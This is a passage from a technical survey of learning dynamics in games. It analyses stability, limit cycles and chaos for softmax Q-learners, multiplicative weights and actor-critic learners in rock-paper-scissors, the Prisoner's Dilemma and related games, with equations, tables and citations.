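Until recently, theorists had to establish the stability of such cycles game by game. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that a repeating sequence of pure strategies is stable under the best-response dynamic if and only if it is stable under the replicator equation. A sequence is stable if learners from some open set of starting points follow it. An eigenvalue test can determine in polynomial time whether a given sequence is stable, in games with any number of players.

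They also found a sufficient condition for stability that requires no calculation. Draw an arrow between two outcomes whenever one player can move from the first to the second by changing action without losing payoff. If no arrows lead out of a cycle, it is stable. The tie-free cycle in rock-paper-scissors meets this condition when ε is below −1 for both players, as in the games with strict preferences that Shapley covered. For ε between −1 and 1, a losing player can always improve by moving to a tie, so arrows lead out of the cycle and the eigenvalue test is needed. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro showed that under the replicator equation, the cycle attracts almost all nearby play when ε_X + ε_Y is negative. By the equivalence, it is then stable under the best-response dynamic too, so softmax learners at very low temperatures should be able to follow a cycle close to it.

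With positive tie payoffs, two separate learners may not stay on the triangle of self-play. Suppose both are playing rock and X switches to paper slightly before Y. X has then seen a little more rock from Y, and Y a little more paper from X, so Y has the stronger reason to play scissors and makes the next switch first. The lead then passes back and forth between the players. In the limit of low temperature with ε = 0.3, each lead is about 1.56 times as long as the one before. In this limit, the leads shrink only when ε is above about 0.45. Near T_c, differences between the players always die out, so for smaller tie payoffs there must be a temperature in between at which the two learners fall out of step.

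## From regular cycles to chaos

Two learners whose strategies have diverged can play chaotically. Chaos is impossible in self-play because the path through the triangle can't cross itself. Once the path has gone around the centre, it stays on one side of the loop it has made, so it can only wind inwards or outwards until it reaches the centre or a cycle.

Two separate learners in rock-paper-scissors move through four dimensions, where one path can pass over another without crossing it. Learners with only two actions each can also have four dimensions. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The game switches between two situations, and each player has a separate probability for each, which gives four dimensions. Without exploration,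 the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive when the discount factor, the weight players give to future rewards, is high enough. With an exploration parameter of 0.1, it is negative at every discount factor.

### How the set of states stretches and folds

Sato and colleagues attribute the chaos in rock-paper-scissors to a combination of adaptation, forgetting and cyclic payoffs. Adaptation drives neighbouring states apart, forgetting squeezes them together in other directions, and the cyclic payoffs keep bending the paths back to where they have been. A set of nearby states therefore repeatedly stretches, thins and folds over on itself.

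According to the eigenvalue formula, when ε_X = 0.5, ε_Y = −0.3, T_X = 0.0198 and T_Y = 0.01, disturbances near the centre grow by about 21 per cent per revolution in two of the four dimensions and shrink by about 40 per cent in the other two. After ten revolutions, a small ball of starting points has stretched to about 6 times its original width in the growing directions and shrunk to about 1/150 of it in the others.

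Growth near the centre could still end in a regular cycle. Chaos also requires neighbouring states to keep separating far from the centre, and ties can allow this. Suppose X plays almost only rock and Y almost only paper, so that X is losing. If we ignore forgetting, the log-odds of scissors against rock rise at a rate of 2, and those of paper against rock rise at a rate of 1.5, because paper only ties. If scissors starts 20 below rock on this scale, it overtakes rock after 10 units of time, unless paper does so sooner.

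| Paper's starting log-odds against rock | Time paper needs | X changes to | Y then changes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 9.3 | paper (a tie) | scissors |
| −16 | 10.7 | scissors (a win) | rock |

Two matches that are close together but on opposite sides of −15 take different routes from here. Both eventually return to the same corners, because every action loses to another and forgetting limits how far the log-odds can drift.

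Without forgetting, the same branching produced the endless chaotic transient that moves ever closer to pure strategies. Forgetting keeps the state a bounded distance from pure strategies and turns the transient into an attractor, but a high enough temperature makes the centre stable and removes the chaos. Similarly, in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added random errors to three other learning rules and found that the errors could lead to limit cycles and chaotic orbits, but could also suppress chaos and bring the players to the Nash equilibrium.

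### Period doubling

Sato and colleagues studied the transition to chaos by lowering X's temperature and keeping everything else in the example fixed. The growth rates below come from the eigenvalue formula, and the outcomes come from their simulations.

| T_X | Growth per revolution at the centre | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.0550 | negative | the centre is stable |
| 0.025 | 17% | limit cycle |
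| 0.021 | 20% | limit cycle |
| 0.0198 | 21% | chaotic attractor |
| 0.01 | 27% | chaotic play, after a very long transient |

The growth rate hardly changes between the cycle at 0.021 and the chaos at 0.0198, so the linear calculation can't show where chaos begins. The stability of the cycle itself does change.

To see how, we can record the state each time it crosses a fixed slice, called a Poincaré section, in one direction, as in the zero-sum game. A simple limit cycle always crosses at the same point. If the learners start slightly off the cycle, each trip around it multiplies their displacement by a factor m. When m = 0.8, they return gradually from one side. When m = −0.8, they still return, but they land on alternate sides, with displacements of 1, −0.8, 0.64 and so on. Once m falls below −1, the alternating displacements grow instead.

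Nonlinear effects can stop this growth while the displacements are still small. The state then alternates between two crossing points, so the orbit closes only after two circuits and its period has doubled. X's highest probability of rock might be 70 per cent in one circuit, 60 per cent in the next and then 70 per cent again. This can't happen in self-play, because a path that landed on alternate sides of the cycle would have to cross it.

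The doubled cycle can lose stability in the same way, giving cycles that close after four rounds, then eight, and so on. In the 1970s, the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered that the interval between successive doublings eventually shrinks by a factor of about 4.67 each time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within a finite range of temperatures, and beyond that range the orbit can be chaotic.

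The players' mixes also become more extreme. Sato and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is log 3 for the equal mix and 0 for a pure strategy. At T_X = 0.025, each player's entropy varies between log 2 and log 3, so it never falls below that of an even choice between two actions. At T_X = 0.01, it varies between 0 and log 3, so at times both players are almost completely predictable.

### Which tie payoffs lead to chaos

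In Sato and Crutchfield's simulations, with ε_X = 0.5 and both temperatures at 0.01, the centre is stable only in a narrow band around ε_Y = −0.5. It is unstable in the 22 per cent of the range below that band, where the tie payoffs have a negative sum, and in the 72 per cent above it, where the sum is positive.

Their limit cycle (ε_Y = 0.025) and chaotic attractor (ε_Y = −0.365) both come from the part with a positive sum. They found that the largest of the four Lyapunov exponents was positive over a significant fraction of the range, and that the two smallest were always negative. On an attractor that isn't a rest point, one exponent must be zero, because two points on the same path neither separate nor converge on average. These simulations of two learners therefore had at most one positive exponent.

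Sato and Crutchfield observed chaos only when ε_X + ε_Y was positive. This may be partly because, with a negative sum and no forgetting, the tie-free cycle attracts almost all nearby play, and the players have no reason to leave it through ties. But that result covers only nearby play, so a chaotic attractor could still exist elsewhere.

This observation comes from simulations, which can miss a narrow band of chaotic parameter values or an attractor that few starting points reach. The absence of chaos is proved only for games close to zero-sum. At these temperatures, the argument based on the players' total distance from the centre, E, rules out chaos for ε_Y between about −0.554 and −0.446.

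### Three players

In the three-player game of Sato and colleagues, a player who beats both others gets 2, and a player who loses to both gets −2. Two players who beat the third get 1 each, and two who lose to the third get −1 each. The round is a tie if all three choose the same action or all three choose different ones, and each player then gets their own tie payoff. If all tie payoffs are zero, the game is the same as playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors against each opponent separately and adding up the results.

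All three players had a temperature of 0.01 in the simulations.

| ε_X | ε_Y | ε_Z | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.365 | 0.8 | 0.935 | limit cycle |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | chaos |

The equation for E shows how these outcomes can coexist with a stable centre. For three players with the same temperature it becomes

dE/dt = (ε_X + ε_Y + ε_Z)·(P − 1/3) − T·(J_X + J_Y + J_Z),

with P, the probability of a tie, and the J terms as before. With two players, P − 1/3 is a sum of products of two deviations from the centre, so near the centre it shrinks at the same pace as the J terms. With three players it depends on products of three deviations. Halving every deviation divides the push from ties by eight but the pull of forgetting only by about four, so forgetting always wins close enough to the centre.

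In the chaotic example, E can rise only if at least one player is further from the equal mix than a mix of about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Players who start close enough to the equal mix will settle there, while others with the same payoffs and temperature may never do so. If the three tie payoffs sum to zero, the first term is zero and the players converge from any starting point.

The six Lyapunov exponents in the chaotic case are 0.0452, 0.0065, −0.0003, −0.0192, −0.0385 and −0.0536. Two are positive, so neighbouring states separate in two independent directions, which is impossible in the two-player simulations. A small gap grows at the rate of the largest exponent, doubling every 15 units of time, or in less than one and a half revolutions. The third exponent should be exactly zero, so its value indicates the size of the numerical error. The six values add up to −0.06, as they should, because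 forgetting shrinks volumes at a rate of 0.01 in each of the six dimensions.

The exponents also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension, called the Kaplan–Yorke dimension. It is the number of exponents, taken from the largest down, that can be added while the total stays positive, plus the fraction of the next one that would bring the total to zero. Here the first four add up to 0.0321 and the next is −0.0385, so the dimension is about 4 + 0.0321/0.0385 = 4.83. This is close to the limit of about five dimensions for extrapolation estimated in 2002.

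### How to tell chaos from other irregular motion

A graph of the players' probabilities is rarely enough to identify chaos, because quasi-periodic motion also never repeats exactly. Quasi-periodic motion combines two or more rotations whose periods have no common multiple. Lyapunov exponents and the points where a trajectory crosses a slice of the state space distinguish it from chaos.

| Long-run motion | Lyapunov exponents | Crossings of a slice |
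|---|---|---|
| Rest point | all negative | none |
| Limit cycle | one zero, the rest negative | a finite set of points |
| Quasi-periodic | at least two zero, none positive | a closed curve, if there are two rotations |
| Chaotic | at least one positive | infinitely many scattered points |

It is hard to tell whether a small exponent is really zero. On a regular orbit of a system without forgetting, the gap between neighbouring trajectories typically grows in proportion to time, so a simulation of length t gives an exponent of roughly (ln t)/t even though the true value is zero. For t = 10,000 this is 0.0009, about the size of the values for regular orbits in the zero-sum game. A longer run helps separate the two cases, because the estimate keeps shrinking toward zero on a regular orbit but settles near a positive value on a chaotic one.

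Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, computed all the Lyapunov exponents at once. They discarded the first 150,000 steps, then followed a set of tiny displacements alongside the trajectory, one for each dimension. From time to time they made the displacements perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth.

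**Transients.** Even a correct Lyapunov exponent can describe motion that eventually stops. In the two-player example with T_X = T_Y = 0.01, Sato and colleagues report a transient lasting about 10⁸ time units, which is some nine million revolutions and a million times the learners' memory of 1/T = 100 units.

By comparison, Sanders and colleagues stopped their simulations of larger games after 500,000 steps, or about 25,000 of these units. They classified a run as a rest point if every probability had stopped varying by more than 1 per cent, and as a cycle if the state kept returning to within 0.1 per cent of an earlier one. They counted everything else as chaotic, so that category could include quasi-periodic motion and slow transients. They also saw runs that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a rest point, especially when the players had long memories and weakly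 aligned interests.

Real learners draw their moves at random from their softmax probabilities, so two simulated matches with different random numbers will separate even if the centre is stable. A better test for chaos is to run two copies with the same random numbers but slightly different starting estimates. If the gap between them closes, the irregularity comes from chance. If the gap grows while it is still small, the learning process itself amplifies it.

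Chaotic play can still be forecast over short periods. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) fits a model to the zero-sum game with ε = 0.25 and no forgetting. The model's predictions stay within 0.01 of the true trajectory for at least eight Lyapunov times. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time and about 3,000 in eight. At the largest exponent for this game in the earlier table, 0.049, eight Lyapunov times last about 15 revolutions.

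A positive exponent in a simulation also doesn't prove chaos. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) points out that the numerical results on learning in games, including those on rock-paper-scissors, don't establish chaos in the formal sense of Li and Yorke. Their definition requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. The first proof of Li-Yorke chaos for learning in games was for a different rule, multiplicative weights, in a game where two players each choose between two options and an option becomes worse if both choose it.

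### Games with many actions

Rock-paper-scissors has few actions and an unusually symmetric payoff table, so its chaos might not be typical of other games. Galla and Farmer tested this by drawing games at random. Each of two players had 50 actions, so the state had 98 dimensions. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution, with a correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the two sets of payoffs are unrelated. The players used softmax choice and updated all their estimates from expected payoffs, as in the equation of motion for rock-paper-scissors.

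Across these results, learning generally settles when the temperature α/β is high and the game is close to zero-sum, and it becomes unstable as the temperature falls or the payoffs become less opposed. Sanders and colleagues found that two-player zero-sum games become chaotic only in the limit of zero temperature, which agrees with the convergence theorem for such games. But with three or more players, they found chaos in zero-sum games over a range of positive temperatures. The theorem doesn't apply to these games because it covers players who meet in pairs, and here each payoff depends on everyone's action at once.

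The thresholds are also of similar size. For two players with unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues calculate the boundary to be √e, or 1.65, in their scaled units. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, this is a temperature of 1.65/√N for N actions, or 0.23 for 50 actions. The highest threshold for two players in rock-paper-scissors is 0.33.

The motion beyond the threshold is far more complicated than in rock-paper-scissors. Galla and Farmer found limit cycles and chaotic attractors of many different dimensions. On the most complicated attractor they illustrate, an action could be very likely for a short time and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The dimension was highest for Γ near −0.6 and long memories, and they could not explain why. Their averages are least reliable there, because they excluded runs whose estimated dimension had not stabilised, which left only a small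 fraction of runs at very high dimensions.

Galla and Farmer argue that the dimension of the attractor determines whether anyone can exploit the pattern of play. An observer can forecast motion on a low-dimensional attractor by looking for similar situations in the past. On a high-dimensional attractor, similar situations are so rare that no reasonable amount of data would be enough, and the play is effectively random. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable, in the sense that any learning algorithm would produce such high-dimensional motion. Two-player rock-paper-scissors can't be an example, since its state has only four dimensions.

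Instability doesn't always lead to chaos. In the published version, Galla and Farmer (2013) distinguish three regimes: a single stable rest point, a very large number of stable rest points, and chaos. In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) report that below the critical temperature, learning is typically chaotic if the players' payoffs are opposed, and it ends at one of many rest points if they are aligned. Limit cycles occur occasionally when the payoffs are nearly unrelated.

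Galla and Farmer also suggest that people may learn in or near the chaotic regime, because models fitted to laboratory games give an α/β of about 0.03. This is weak evidence because the fitted values vary considerably between games and the games had few actions. The ratio is also in units of payoff, so a value of 0.03 means little without the size of the stakes.

Longer memory leads to chaos in these random games, but *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2023) reports the opposite. In its model, many interacting agents each take the action with the best average reward so far. As memory shortens, learning goes from converging to oscillating to chaotic. The two results are compatible because memory loss has a different effect in each model. In Galla and Farmer's simulations β is fixed, so a higher memory loss α raises the temperature and makes the players more random. Agents that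 always take the best action have zero temperature at any α, so a shorter memory only makes each new reward change their estimates more, as a higher learning rate would.

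## Learning rate and discount factor as causes of instability

In the continuous-time equation, the learning rate only sets how fast the learners move along their path, and the discount factor does not appear. But the algorithms update their estimates in steps of finite size, and ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate of the action just played. Either difference can destabilize an equilibrium that is stable in the equation.

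### Batch learning and the size of the step

Batch Q-learning isolates the effect of the learning rate because it updates all three estimates at once from a batch of rounds. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, derived a deterministic rule for such learners by letting the batch grow without limit. According to Goll and colleagues, the rule matches simulated learners for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones.

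In log-probabilities, one update is

p → (1 − η)·p + (η/T)·A·softmax(q),
q → (1 − η)·q + (η/T)·B·softmax(p).

Suppose that ties pay nothing and that both players are close to the centre. Forgetting multiplies a disturbance by 1 − η. Wins and losses add a step at right angles to the disturbance, with a length of η/(√3·T) times its own. By Pythagoras' theorem, one update multiplies the length of the disturbance by

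√[(1 − η)² + η²/(3T²)].

This factor is below 1, and the centre is stable, exactly when

**η < 6T²/(1 + 3T²).**

At T = 0.1 the limit is 0.06/1.03, or about 0.058.

| Learning rate η (T = 0.1) | Left after forgetting | Sideways step | Length after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.058 | 0.992 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.289 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.577 | 1.069 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.155 | 1.405 |

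At η = 0.1, the learners circle the equilibrium once every 11 updates, and the disturbance roughly doubles each time around. Learners at η = 0.05 converge, but no faster than learners at η = 0.01. Convergence is fastest at η ≈ 0.029, half the stability limit, where each update shrinks the disturbance by 1.5 per cent.

The centre loses stability because a batch learner overshoots. In continuous time, the direction of the update turns as the state moves around the centre. A batch learner keeps the direction fixed for a whole step, so it moves along the tangent of the circle and lands slightly outside it. In each step, the overshoot increases the distance from the centre by a fraction of about η²/(6T²), and forgetting reduces it by a fraction η. Halving the learning rate η halves the effect of forgetting but quarters the overshoot, so at any positive temperature T, a small enough learning rate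 makes the centre stable.

The limit on the learning rate reaches 1 at T = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Above that temperature, no learning rate up to 1 can destabilise the centre. The centre is stable when T² > η/(6 − 3η), which gives a minimum temperature of 0.04 for η = 0.01 and 0.13 for η = 0.1. A zero-sum game therefore has a threshold temperature, although the continuous-time equation has none.

Tie payoffs lower the limit further because they offset some of the damping. When both players' tie payoffs are 0.1, or both are −0.1, the limit at T = 0.1 falls from 0.058 to 0.039.

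Once η passes the limit η_c, a pair of rotating disturbances starts to grow, which is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. For one strategy playing itself, the softmax expansion used earlier for the limit cycle also gives a stable cycle here. At low temperatures, each log-probability swings by about √(8(η/η_c − 1)/3) on either side of its value at the centre. At T = 0.1 and η = 0.06, only 3 per cent above the limit, the probability of rock swings between about 24 and 43 per cent.

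The same calculation may explain why the network simulations by Hussain and colleagues needed higher temperatures in larger groups where everyone played everyone. If a network multiplies the speed of rotation by μ, the minimum temperature becomes μ·√(η/(6 − 3η)). On a ring, μ is 2 for any number of players. With 15 fully connected players, μ is 14, and at η = 0.1 the minimum is 1.85, far above what small tie payoffs would require. Whether the overshoot explains the full effect depends on the learning rate in the simulations.

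### Learners without forgetting always spiral outwards

If the learners forget nothing, each update adds β times the payoffs to the log-probabilities. This is the multiplicative weights update, the discrete counterpart of the replicator equation. Nothing offsets the overshoot, so each update near the centre multiplies a disturbance by √(1 + β²/3), which is above 1 for every β. The disturbance grows by 20 per cent per revolution at β = 0.1 and by 1.8 per cent at β = 0.01.

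The same happens far from the centre. An update changes X's distance from the centre, D_X, by

log Σᵢ xᵢ·exp(β(Ay)ᵢ) − βε_X/3.

The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average of the exponents, so the first term is at least β times X's expected payoff, with equality only when all three actions earn the same. When the corresponding expression for Y is added, the expected payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. E, the sum of the two distances, therefore rises at every update unless both players are exactly at the centre. The replicator equation conserves E only because this increase is proportional to β² per update and disappears as the steps shrink.

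*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved this for all zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action. The result also covers players with different step sizes, step sizes that decrease over time, and networks of players. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that any constant step size drives play to the boundary, where some action has probability zero. Researchers had expected the algorithm to behave like the replicator equation, whose orbits stay away from the boundary.

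*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) gives stronger theorems about how extreme the strategies become in almost all zero-sum games. Classical rock-paper-scissors fails an assumption of one of these theorems, but its strategies still drift to the boundary. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, note that the time averages of the strategies approach approximate equilibria while the strategies themselves move away from equilibrium.

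The order of the updates also matters. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) uses the tangent picture to explain the overshoot in a related algorithm, and has the players update in turn instead of simultaneously. In a linear calculation for rock-paper-scissors, the outward and inward errors cancel when Y responds to X's new mix instead of its old one. Without forgetting, a small disturbance then circles without growing if β is below about 3.5. With forgetting, each pair of updates multiplies the disturbance's size by exactly 1 − η, and the limit on η at T = 0.1 rises from 0.058 to about 0.29.

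Rotation makes the outward drift unavoidable in simultaneous learning. Nothing rotates in a congestion game, where many drivers choose between two routes that slow down as more people use them. If too many drivers take one route, they move to the other. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) shows that multiplicative weights converge in such a game only if the intensity of choice, scaled by population size, does not exceed 2/(b(1 − b)), where b is the equilibrium share of drivers on the first route. Below this limit, which is 8 for b = 1/2, the drivers converge without memory loss. Above it, they overshoot from one side to the other by growing amounts, and *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) traces how this leads to chaos through period doubling, which memory loss can prevent. When Metaxas and Sapsis added a slowly adjusting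 belief about the risk of accidents, the state became two-dimensional and could rotate, and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations appeared.

Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) use rock-paper-scissors in *Mutation-bias learning* to illustrate why an equilibrium that is stable in continuous time may be unstable when learning takes discrete steps. A neutrally stable centre has no damping, so any overshoot makes it unstable. Their algorithm adds a small pull towards a fixed mixed strategy, much as forgetting does. They proved that in zero-sum games the algorithm keeps returning to any neighbourhood of its rest point, even with steps of fixed size.

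### When only the chosen action's estimate changes

Incremental Q-learning, the original algorithm, updates only the chosen action's estimate. It moves that estimate toward r + γ·max Q, the reward plus γ times the agent's highest current estimate.

Goll and colleagues studied what this does to two softmax learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 1 and η = 0.01. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The continuous-time equation and the batch rule both predict convergence within a few hundred rounds to a quantal response equilibrium where each player cooperates 22.7 per cent of the time.

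In two simulated runs with γ = 0.8 and estimates that started at zero, play seemed to settle but later changed to a lasting oscillation. The change came after about 70,000 rounds when the initial cooperation probabilities were 0.5 and 0.48. When they were 0.9 and 0.7, the players appeared to have learned to cooperate, but after about two million rounds they fell into the same oscillation. Goll and colleagues call such long plateaus metastable phases.

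To explain them, they replaced the random update with its average. Because an agent updates action i only when it plays it, the average change is proportional to the action's probability:

Qᵢ → Qᵢ + η·xᵢ·[(Ay)ᵢ + γ·max Q − Qᵢ].

The rest point is the same as before, but its stability now depends on γ. At T = 1 it is stable up to about γ = 0.75, where it loses stability in a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation and a stable limit cycle appears. From about γ = 0.95, disturbances grow without rotating.

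A short calculation reproduces these values and shows where the instability comes from. For disturbances that move the two players in opposite directions, the average rule has two eigenvalues, and their sum, in units of η per round, is

−1 + 0.423 + 0.773γ.

In Goll and colleagues' model, the sum of three terms determines whether a small difference between the players grows. Forgetting contributes −1, the influence of each player on the other contributes 0.423, and the third term is the discount factor γ multiplied by the probability of defection. Defection has the highest estimated value, so if that estimate is too high, the error feeds back into its own target, and a high γ makes it persist. The sum reaches zero at γ = 0.746. Above this value, disturbances that are the same for both players still die out, so learners with identical starting points converge, while learners with almost identical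 ones end up oscillating.

Even when the learners converge, they can take a very long time. If both start with a cooperation probability of 0.9, the paper gives a convergence time of 40 million steps in one place and 4 billion in another.

The plateaus occur because agents rarely update their estimates for actions they rarely choose. Suppose agent 2 almost always defects. Its estimate for defection soon reaches its target of about 10.4, while the target for cooperation is about 9.1. With accurate estimates, agent 2 would cooperate about 22 per cent of the time. But its estimate for cooperation is still far below 9.1, so agent 2 rarely cooperates and the estimate rarely changes. If the gap between the two estimates is 5 instead of 1.3, agent 2 cooperates in about one round in 150.

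Once the estimate has caught up, agent 2 cooperates more often. This raises agent 1's payoffs from both actions, but agent 1 mostly defects, so its estimate for defection rises faster and its cooperation collapses. Agent 2's rewards then fall, which lowers its estimate for defection and makes it cooperate even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the cycle repeats.

Initial estimates also matter. When Goll and colleagues started them at 25, the highest value that γ = 0.8 allows, the metastable phases disappeared but the oscillations remained. The phases disappeared because each action returned less than the agent expected, so the agent kept trying both. Goll (2026), in *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective*, found the same phenomena in learners that remember the previous round and keep values for joint actions.

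Using an averaged rule has some theoretical support. The limit theorem in *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) applies to an incremental Q-table with softmax choice and a small share of uniformly random choices.

### What carries over to rock-paper-scissors

At the centre of the symmetric game, each player chooses every action a third of the time, so no estimate lags behind the others. All three also equal their targets there, so a small change in how often an agent plays an action has no first-order effect on its estimate. Near the centre, the average rule therefore becomes

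change in Qᵢ = (η/3)·[change in (Ay)ᵢ + γ·change in max Q − Qᵢ's own deviation].

The discount term is the same for all three actions, so it cancels in softmax, and γ drops out of the linear stability condition. What remains is the batch rule with η/3 in place of η. The temperature thresholds that follow from the tie payoffs therefore hold for ordinary Q-learning with small steps, except that everything happens three times more slowly. The limit on the learning rate becomes three times higher:

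η < 18T²/(1 + 3T²).

| Temperature | Limit on η, batch | Limit on η, incremental |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| 0.2 | 0.214 | 0.643 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | none up to 1 |
| 0.6 | none up to 1 | none up to 1 |

This limit describes the average motion. It does not include the random scatter of individual rounds.

The stability condition does depend on γ if rewards are multiplied by 1 − γ, as Barfuss and colleagues do to keep values on the same scale as payoffs. This scaling has the same effect as raising the temperature from T to T/(1 − γ). With it, batch learners at T = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 behave like learners at T = 1 and γ = 0, and no learning rate up to 1 destabilises the centre. Without it, the centre is stable only if the learning rate is below 0.058.

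The discount factor can also affect stability while the estimates are still rising from their starting values to their long-run level, which is ε/(3(1 − γ)) at the centre. During this rise, the estimate for an action that the agent plays slightly more often grows slightly faster, so the agent plays that action even more often. Near the centre, this reduces the damping from forgetting from T to T − b, where b is the amount by which the common target exceeds the common estimate.

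At ε = 0.3 and T = 0.15, the centre is stable. But if the estimates start at zero, b starts at 0.1, which is large enough to make disturbances grow for a while. With γ = 0, b fades quickly, and a disturbance that is the same for both players grows by only 11 per cent before it shrinks. With γ = 0.9, the estimates' long-run level is ten times higher, and the disturbance grows by a factor of 2.8 over about 2,000 rounds at η = 0.01. Estimates that start too high add damping, as Goll and colleagues' high initial values did.

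Away from the centre, when one action dominates, its estimate is also max Q, so the estimate moves towards r/(1 − γ) at a rate of η(1 − γ). Suppose X plays almost only rock, starts with all estimates at zero, and wins for 100 rounds at η = 0.01 before Y changes to paper. With γ = 0, rock's estimate climbs to 0.63 and takes 49 losing rounds to fall back to zero. With γ = 0.9, it climbs to 0.95 and takes 91. A learner with a higher γ therefore keeps playing a losing action for longer, which could make cycles at low temperatures slower and wider.

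Metastable phases may be shorter in rock-paper-scissors than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an opponent can punish any pure strategy. But the opponent first has to discover the winning reply. If its estimate for that reply is 1 below its highest estimate, it tries the reply about once in 22,000 rounds at T = 0.1.

If wins with different actions have different payoffs, the players no longer choose the three actions equally often at the rest point. The discount term then enters the updates of the more common actions more often, so it no longer cancels. In the earlier game where a win with rock is worth 2, players at low temperatures choose paper about half the time. For small learning rates, the slowest rotating disturbance in this game shrinks at a rate of 0.31η per round when γ = 0, 0.24η when γ = 0.9, and about 0.23η as γ approaches 1. Discounting therefore weakens the damping in this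 game by at most about a quarter and can't destabilise the equilibrium on its own.

The Prisoner's Dilemma differs because one player's cooperation raises the other player's payoff from both actions. The learned value of the more frequently updated action reflects this gain sooner, which produces the 0.423 in the earlier sum. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, a change in one player's mix raises the other player's payoff from some actions and lowers it from others, so it mostly rotates the disturbance.

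These predictions about starting values, low temperatures and unequal payoffs are untested. No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run two incremental softmax Q-learners on rock-paper-scissors. The closest study, *Decoding species coexistence* (2025), places three cyclically competing species on a spatial grid and gives each species a shared Q-table. Individuals explore at random until the tables converge, after which the tables guide them. The learning species coexist at levels of mobility that would drive species with fixed mobility to extinction. The study has no softmax choice between rock, paper and scissors, so it can't show whether the centre is stable for softmax learners.

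### Discounting when actions change the situation

In the standard game, an action in one round does not affect the situation in the next, so discounting does not change how the actions compare once the value estimates are accurate. Discounting can affect the comparison if the players' actions determine the situation they face in the next round.

In *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of Matching Pennies with two situations. Player 1 wins if the coins match in one situation and if they differ in the other. The game switches between them whenever player 1 chooses the first action. Each player uses an actor-critic method, in which one component estimates the value of each situation and another adjusts the player's action probabilities. The players learn from large batches, and their value estimates adapt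 much faster than their action probabilities, so the incremental lag has no effect.

| Discount factor γ | Motion without an entropy term |
|---|---|
| 0 | periodic orbits, with the two situations independent of each other |
| 0.5 | quasi-periodic motion on a torus |
| 0.95 | chaos |

The largest Lyapunov exponent is zero up to a critical value of the discount factor γ and positive above it. At γ = 0.95, a change of 0.001 in the starting point eventually led to a different trajectory, while at γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 it made no visible difference. A player who cares about the future has to weigh a win now against a better position in the next round, and the value of that position depends on how both players behave in the other situation. Discounting thus couples two motions that would otherwise be separate, and can produce chaos.

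Adding an entropy term that rewards randomness to the objective restores convergence. The term enters the learning equation exactly as forgetting does, and its coefficient plays the role of the temperature. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, learners started from ten random points all reached the equal mix.

When learners condition their choices on the previous round, rock-paper-scissors has nine states, one for each possible outcome. Each player then has a separate mixed strategy for each state, and an action influences which mixed strategy the opponent will use next. The cancellation of γ at the centre relied on there being a single state, so it needs a new proof for learners with memory.

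## Random sampling, large populations and human players

The deterministic rules for batch and incremental learning replace random play with its average. In a real match, a player sees one move per round, and a lucky run with rock raises the player's estimate of rock's value even if the opponent has not changed strategy. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, calculated that near a stable centre this randomness can keep two softmax learners circling for as long as they play.

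### Cycles that noise keeps alive

Galla's players update their estimates once every n rounds. They use the opponent's observed moves to work out what each of their own three actions would have earned, so no estimate lags behind the others. As n grows, this becomes the batch rule, and Galla's stability threshold is the same as the limit on η derived earlier. In the main rock-paper-scissors example, ties have zero payoff, η = 0.01 and T = 0.1, so the learning rate is about a sixth of its limit. Deterministic learners then spiral into the centre, while learners who sample ten moves per update keep oscillating around it.

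The size of the oscillation follows from a balance between sampling noise and damping. At the centre, one observed move gives X payoffs of 0, 1 and −1 for the three actions, in an order that depends on the move. Averaged over n moves, this adds a random error with variance 2η²/(3T²n) to each log-probability. Forgetting and rotation together multiply the variance already present by (1 − η)² + η²/(3T²). In the long run the gain equals the loss, which for small η gives a variance of about

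η/(3T²n).

A probability near 1/3 changes by a third as much as its logarithm. With the exact factors, the results are:

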